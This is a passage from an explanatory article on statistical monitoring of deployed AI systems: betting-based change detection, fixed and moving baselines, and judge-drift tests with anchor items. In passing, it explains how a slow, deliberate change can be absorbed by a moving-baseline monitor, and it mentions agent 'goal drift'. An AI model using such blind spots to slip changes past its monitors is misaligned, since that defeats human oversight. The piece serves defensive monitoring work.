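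The single thresholds raised alarms about halfway through a wrong solution. The E-valuator versions detected more wrong solutions, but much later. Part of this difference in timing may arise because Schirmer and colleagues averaged delay over the runs that each method detected. A method that also catches difficult cases near the end will then look slower, even if it is just as fast on the easy ones.

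The E-valuator version with the held-out threshold detected the most on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, while the simple thresholds did best on a dataset of single harmful exchanges. The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of method. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the mathematics checker with Mistral's own token probabilities, detection at a false-alarm target of about 30% fell from over 90% to around 50%.

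A simple threshold therefore seems a reasonable first choice for tasks that end after a limited number of steps. Calibrating it on task maxima, as described earlier, already accounts for repeated checks within a run. An e-process is more useful when monitoring has no natural end, or when evidence has to build up across many runs.

### When the bets are not fair

All these guarantees depend on fair payoffs, which the problems from earlier sections can undermine. Suppose an operator computes p-values from a Gaussian formula, but the scores follow the Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. A score 3.42 standard deviations from the mean has a Gaussian p-value of 0.000625, for which the payoff 0.5/√p is 20. Nearly 1% of normal scores are at least that extreme, and any one of them would raise an alarm from a starting wealth of 1. Rank-based p-values avoid this, and so do rules that limit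 the payoff from a single score.

Dependence between observations is harder to fix. With the duplicated log from the CUSUM example, each payoff counts twice, so wealth is the square of its correct value. It reaches 20 when the correct value is 4.5, so Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm to 22% instead of 5%. Less obvious dependence has similar effects. Combining each run's observations into one score, or betting on residuals from a model of the dependence, can help.

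A fair bet also doesn't measure whether a change matters. With enough data, a conformal test martingale can raise an alarm because users have started writing longer prompts, even if the model handles them well. Richter and colleagues' tolerance excludes small changes in a behaviour score, and some test martingales adapt to benign changes in the inputs.

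## Finding out what changed: the system, its inputs or the monitor

When scores change, the operator has to find out whether the system has become worse, its users are asking for different things, or the monitor itself has changed. Whether the operator notices the change depends on the baseline, which is the standard of normal that the monitor compares new scores with. If the baseline is fixed, every large and lasting change eventually raises alarms, even a harmless one. If the baseline keeps updating, harmless changes stop raising alarms, but so do harmful changes that develop slowly.

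### Fixed and moving baselines

Suppose a monitor computes one Gaussian score a day with a standard deviation of 1, and the average score rises by 0.02 a day. After 100 days, the average is 2.0 above a fixed baseline. If the baseline is instead the mean of the previous 30 days, which are 15.5 days old on average, it lags by 15.5 × 0.02 = 0.31, and the gap never grows beyond that. The table gives the chance of an alarm under the three-sigma rule, ignoring the small random error in the moving average.

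| Day | Gap from fixed baseline | Chance of an alarm that day | Gap from 30-day baseline | Chance of an alarm that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.27% | 0 | 0.27% |
| 50 | 1.0 | 2.3% | 0.31 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 16% | 0.31 | 0.4% |
| 150 | 3.0 | 50% | 0.31 | 0.4% |

With the fixed baseline, the monitor raises about four alarms in the first 100 days. If the scores are rising only because users have started writing longer prompts, all four are false alarms. If a real fault is causing the rise, the monitor with the moving baseline will almost never detect it. A moving baseline can also absorb a deliberate change made slowly enough.

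A cumulative sum doesn't solve this problem. With the moving baseline, the average deviation of 0.31 is below the usual CUSUM allowance of 0.5, so the sum keeps falling on average. With the fixed baseline, the sum starts to rise after day 25, whether or not the change is harmful.

A moving baseline can also miss sudden changes. If the average jumps by one standard deviation and stays there, the three-sigma rule with a fixed baseline takes 44 scores on average to raise an alarm. The 30-day baseline has fully adjusted to the new average after 30 days, and the chance of an alarm before then is only about one in four.

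An operator can keep both baselines, using the moving one to find sudden changes and the fixed one to measure the total change since the start. In the example, the mean of days 71 to 100 is 1.7 above the original level, with a random error of 0.18, so the drift is obvious. But neither comparison shows whether the drift is harmful.

### Groups of agents that learn from one another

Some systems have to drift to work properly. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents built on the language model GPT-4o-mini. Each agent had a memory of questions and answers, and asked another agent five questions at each step. The correct answers to ten of the 50 questions changed over time. Agents that never replaced an old answer fell to chance accuracy, about 20%, on those ten. Agents that favoured recent memories stayed much more accurate, but their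 behaviour kept changing.

Helm and colleagues monitored the group by converting the agents' answers into lists of numbers, measuring how far apart the answers were at different times, and reducing the result to one value per step. They used a control chart, which raises an alarm when this value is more than a set number of standard deviations from its reference mean. Ordinary learning caused repeated alarms when the limits were based on steps 100 to 300, but the value stayed mostly within limits based on the previous 200 steps.

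These results come from plots of a simulated system. The calculation also used the whole run, so the value at each step depended on later steps. An operator of a live system would have to set the scale in advance, using a reference period.

Helm and colleagues also prove that a monitor with a moving baseline has a limited time to detect a lasting shift. If scores are independent, the chance of an alarm returns to normal once the window contains only scores from after the shift. They conjecture that no monitor can accept all legitimate learning and still detect every harmful drift. A score that only measures change can't show whether the change is good, so the monitor needs another source of information, such as the correct answers, the inputs or a set of trusted test items.

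### Moving averages combined with Mahalanobis distance

Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, describes an agent monitor that relies heavily on moving baselines. It works as follows:

1. Standardise each of about 15 measurements using its mean and standard deviation over the last 80 observations.
2. Combine the measurements into five scores, which cover capability, robustness, safety, users' experience and cost.
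3. Raise an alarm if any score moves too far from its own exponentially weighted moving average.
4. Compute the Mahalanobis distance of the five scores from their running mean, and raise an alarm if the squared distance exceeds 15.1, the 99% point of the chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom.

The fourth step can find unusual combinations, such as efficiency rising while safety falls. Shukla compared the full monitor with simpler ones.

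| Method | False positives at 95% detection, all faults | Delay in detecting goal drift | False positives, goal drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined monitor | 7.5% | 5.6 seconds | 0.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance only | 10.4% | 10.1 seconds | 3.1% |
| Moving averages only | 12.2% | 9.8 seconds | 2.8% |
| Fixed thresholds | 18.6% | 12.3 seconds | 4.5% |

For this comparison, Shukla injected four kinds of artificial fault into simulated workflows, including goal drift (agents departing from their instructions) and sudden rises in cost, and repeated each experiment ten times. Shukla also used 8,400 events from a real office assistant, in which two people had labelled the anomalies, but reported no separate error rates for these events. The reported delays are also inconsistent. In the text, the improvement over fixed thresholds is 2.3 to 3.9 seconds across all faults, but the table implies 6.7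 seconds for goal drift.

The method can miss steady trends. If a measurement rises at a constant rate, its standardised value settles at a constant level, because the 80-observation mean lags the measurement by a fixed amount. The moving average in the third step then reaches that level, and the deviation disappears. Shukla reports 90% detection at a 10% false-positive rate under simulated gradual drift, but doesn't give the speed of the drift, which largely determines whether a monitor like this can detect it.

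### How new data contaminate a reference pool

The baseline of a rank-based monitor can move even if the operator didn't choose a moving baseline. For example, a conformal test martingale may rank each new score among all the scores so far. Scores recorded after a change then join the comparison pool, so similar scores gradually stop looking unusual.

*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) gives a formula that shows how fast this happens. The formula splits the rank of a new score into its rank among the T scores from before the change and its rank among those from after it. For the ℓ-th score after the change, the scores from before the change make up T/(T + ℓ) of the pool. If there are 1,000 normal scores and every changed score is higher than all of them, the p-value of the 100th changed score can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.09, and that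 of the 1,000th anywhere between 0 and 0.5, even though the size of the change stays the same.

One remedy is to compare every new score with the same fixed reference sample, but a gambler can then profit from that sample's quirks even when nothing has changed, as in the earlier example where 55% of normal scores lay above the calibration median. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) corrects for this by calculating the exact probability of each rank, given the ranks so far, and using it to set fair odds.

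Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, a paper from October 2026, build on a different solution, which Shaer and colleagues introduced earlier the same year. Let p be the share of the n reference scores that are at or below the new score. Without a change, p should average about ½. The payoff per unit of wealth is

1 + κ[η(p − ½) − |η|ε]

where η is a bet between −1 and 1, positive if the gambler expects scores to rise, and κ = 1/(½ + ε) keeps the payoff from falling below zero. The term |η|ε is a tax on every bet. It covers the largest plausible error in the reference sample, which for a chosen risk δ is

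ε = √(log(2/δ)/(2n))

With 1,000 reference scores and δ = 5%, ε is 0.043. If the reference sample's error is at most ε, the bets are never favourable while nothing changes, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5% with the usual threshold of 20. Allowing for the 5% risk that the error is larger, the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 9.75%.

The tax also means that the bets gain on average only if the average of p moves more than ε away from ½. For Gaussian scores, this requires a shift of about 0.15 standard deviations with 1,000 reference scores and about 0.49 with 100. A smaller shift will probably never raise an alarm, however long it lasts.

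Bets also keep losing the tax during a long normal period, so the original version detects late changes slowly unless the operator tunes several settings. Liu and colleagues remove these settings. Much like Farran's mixture, their method divides the initial wealth among betting strategies, one starting at each step, and holds each share in cash until its strategy starts. Later strategies receive smaller shares, but the shares shrink more slowly than Farran's. The strategy that starts at step 1,001 receives about 1/69,000 of the initial wealth, compared with about 1/1,000,000 in Farran's version, so it needs less growth to raise an alarm.

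They tested the method on simulated Gaussian scores and on an image classifier's uncertainty about clean pictures followed by corrupted ones. With 1,000 reference pictures and 8,000 clean pictures before the change, the new method's median delay was 51 pictures, compared with 245 for the original fixed-reference method. When the change came at the start of the simulated data, the methods performed about equally well. The new method kept its false-alarm rate below 5% per stream in both kinds of test. The corrupted pictures had the most severe level of corruption, so these delays don't show how quickly the method would detect a subtle change.

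A fixed reference pool prevents contamination, but harmless changes can still raise alarms, as they do with any fixed baseline.

### Separating changed inputs from changed behaviour

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) deals with harmless changes by adapting only to the inputs. Its example is a hospital model that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. If the hospital starts to see more young adults, and the training data contained many of them, the change is harmless because the model should still work. If it starts to see much older patients than those in the training data, the predictions may be unreliable. If a new strain of bacteria makes children unusually ill, the model will be wrong about patients who look just like earlier ones.

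The method needs a model's predictions, the true outcomes and some calibration cases. It works in five steps:

1. Use the size of the residual as the anomaly score, and run a conformal test martingale on it. This is the main test.
2. Run a second martingale on the inputs alone, with a score based on how far each input lies from its nearest neighbours.
3. When the input test passes a set level, train a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones. Its output gives an estimate of how much more common each kind of input has become.
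4. Weight the calibration cases by that estimate, and continue the main test with weighted p-values. A case's p-value is now the share of the total weight that belongs to cases with residuals at least as large.
5. Raise an alarm if the main test's wealth reaches its threshold.

Suppose an agent's reference calls are half database lookups and half web searches, and searches then grow to 90% of calls. Each reference search gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each lookup 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If 10% of the reference searches and none of the lookups have residuals at least as large as a new call's, the p-value is 5% without the weights and 9% with them. Without the weights, the p-values would be too small on average, and the monitor would accumulate evidence of a fault that doesn't exist.

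The two tests together suggest a diagnosis:

| Main test | Input test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | Alarm | The inputs changed mildly, and reweighting was enough |
| Alarm | Alarm | The inputs moved too far outside past experience |
| Alarm | No alarm | The relation between inputs and outcomes changed |

Reweighting can't mask a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, because the weights depend only on the inputs. This is an advantage over a moving baseline, which adapts to any change in the scores.

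Prinster and colleagues tested mild changes on survey data about medical spending. After the 500th of 3,000 cases, they made some kinds of people more common, which made the model's predictions slightly more reliable. On average over 200 runs, an ordinary conformal test martingale raised an unnecessary alarm and WATCH did not. In a test on small photographs, they brightened more of the pictures, and by a larger amount, at each successive level of change. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm at the mildest level. WATCH crossed its threshold only at the strongest level, which left 30% of the pictures unaltered.

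The evaluation also measured how many cases WATCH needed to detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. It compared WATCH with a method that tracks how often outcomes fall outside the model's prediction intervals.

| Data | WATCH, at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | Interval tracking, same limit | WATCH, average run length of 20,000 | Interval tracking, same run length |
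|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was more than three times as fast under the stricter limit on false alarms. Under the looser limit, it was clearly faster only on the superconductor data. An ordinary martingale was about as fast as WATCH in every case, so WATCH's ability to adapt barely slowed it down.

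The diagnosis can still be wrong. If the inputs and the relation change at the same time, both tests raise alarms, and the operator may blame the inputs alone. Poor weights can also cause an alarm. The guarantee holds only if the weights are correct, and a classifier can only estimate them. Prinster and colleagues have also corrected their theory, which originally left out an assumption about how each case may depend on earlier ones. They say the correction doesn't affect their experiments.

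WATCH also stops adding new cases to its comparison pool only after the input test has detected a change. If the relation between inputs and outcomes changes while the inputs stay the same, the pool keeps growing, and the contamination described above can slow detection. For language models, the need for true outcomes is a greater obstacle. Operators often use a judge's grades instead, and the judge can change too.

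### When the judge changes

Anchor items can show whether a fall in grades comes from a worse system or a stricter judge. They are a fixed set of old answers that people have already graded, and the operator regularly has the current judge regrade them. The answers never change, so any lasting change in their grades must come from the judge. In the earlier example, a customer-service model's average grade fell by 0.3. If the anchors' average fell by the same amount, the judge would probably explain the whole change. If the anchors' grades stayed the same, the cause would be either the system or its inputs, such as harder questions from customers.

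*Who Drifted*, from June 2026, turns this idea into a sequential test. A cheap judge grades every item in a stream, and a stronger judge grades about 30% of them. At every fifth position, the strong judge also grades one of 200 anchors, drawn at random. An e-process, built from separate bets for each grading criterion and direction, then accumulates evidence that the gap between the strong judge's grades and the human grades has moved from its original average. The original judge graded all 200 anchors, so that average has no sampling error if the judge always gives the same item the same grade.

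A second e-process tests for drops in the system's quality. If it raises an alarm, the operator waits for a set number of further items, called the guard window. If the anchor test has raised an alarm by the end of the window, the verdict is that the judge changed. Otherwise, the verdict is that the system changed.

The experiments used 60 simulated streams for each condition, built from real answers and grades. Each stream had 1,200 items, and any change came at item 300. One set of streams contained a chatbot's answers and the other summaries. The first test replaced the strong judge with a newer, slightly more lenient version of Gemini, which raised average grades by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

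The anchor test raised an alarm in all 60 streams of chatbot answers and 50 of the 60 streams of summaries. Two of the 60 chatbot alarms were probably false alarms from before the change, since a later comparison in the paper gives a detection rate of 97%. The median delay was about 500 items for chatbot answers and 555 for summaries. With only 50 anchors and one check every 20 items, the test detected the change in only 4 of the 60 streams of each kind. It never misclassified the judge's leniency as a change in the system, but this is weak evidence because the system monitor detects only falls in quality.

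The second test was harder because the judge received a stricter prompt, which lowered most of its grades and could set off the system monitor. The table gives the number of streams, out of 120, in which the method wrongly attributed the change to the system alone. The system had also become worse in half of these streams.

| Guard window | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 29 | 5 |
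| 150 items | 18 | 1 |
| 300 items | 10 | 0 |

The summaries gave better results because the stricter prompt lowered their grades more, so the anchor test raised its alarms sooner. A longer guard window reduces these errors but delays the response when the system is at fault. If both the judge and the system have changed, the verdict is only that the judge has changed, and the operator then has to recalibrate the judge before checking the system.

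The paper also applied a rolling z-test to the same anchor grades. After every anchor, this test compares the average of recent grades with the original average, at a 5% false-alarm rate per comparison. It raised false alarms in 75% of unchanged streams of chatbot answers and 67% of those of summaries. Overall rates far above 5% were expected because each stream contained 240 anchor checks. The e-process raised false alarms in 3% of streams. A relative of CUSUM with a calibrated threshold also kept false alarms below 10%, but it detected the lenient judge in only 8% of streams of chatbot answers and 40% of streams of summaries.

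Anchors can become outdated if the operator's idea of a good answer changes, and people then have to grade them again. The test also pools all topics, so it is slow to detect a change in the judge that affects only one topic.

### Judges that change in more than their average

Subtracting the anchors' change from the stream's change works only if the judge shifted both by the same amount. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this with judges that graded machine-learning research proposals. They compared the old and new versions of three models on 48 anchors and a larger pool of ordinary proposals. The changes are measured in standard deviations of the grades.

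| New version | Change on anchors | Change on ordinary proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient |
| Gemma 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient |

The anchors gave nearly the right correction for Qwen, but for Gemma they showed a change almost three times as large as the change on ordinary proposals, which was itself too small to distinguish from zero. An operator who used the anchors to correct Gemma's grades would have made the system look better than it was. Two of the three new versions were more lenient than the old ones, so an operator can't assume newer judges are stricter.

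Mistral's worst problem, which the average hid, was that it gave 93% of the ordinary proposals the same grade. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, and it could list more defects in flawed proposals than in sound ones, but its grades no longer reflected the difference. A monitor that used these grades would look stable, and a fault in the system might not change them at all.

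Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change. If only the average grade has moved, the operator can recalibrate the grades. If the judge now ranks cases in a different order, no correction to the old grades can recover the new ones, and the operator has to grade the old cases again. If the grades have collapsed onto a few values, the operator shouldn't use the new judge for that task. They propose about 200 gradings of anchors to tell these changes apart before the new judge goes into use. They chose the limits for this check after seeing some of their data, but the check then gave the matching diagnosis for two later pairs of judges.

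The check has to use the operator's own task and prompt, because the result can depend on both. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in Mistral's grades, and the same version's reviews of computer code still distinguished good work from bad.
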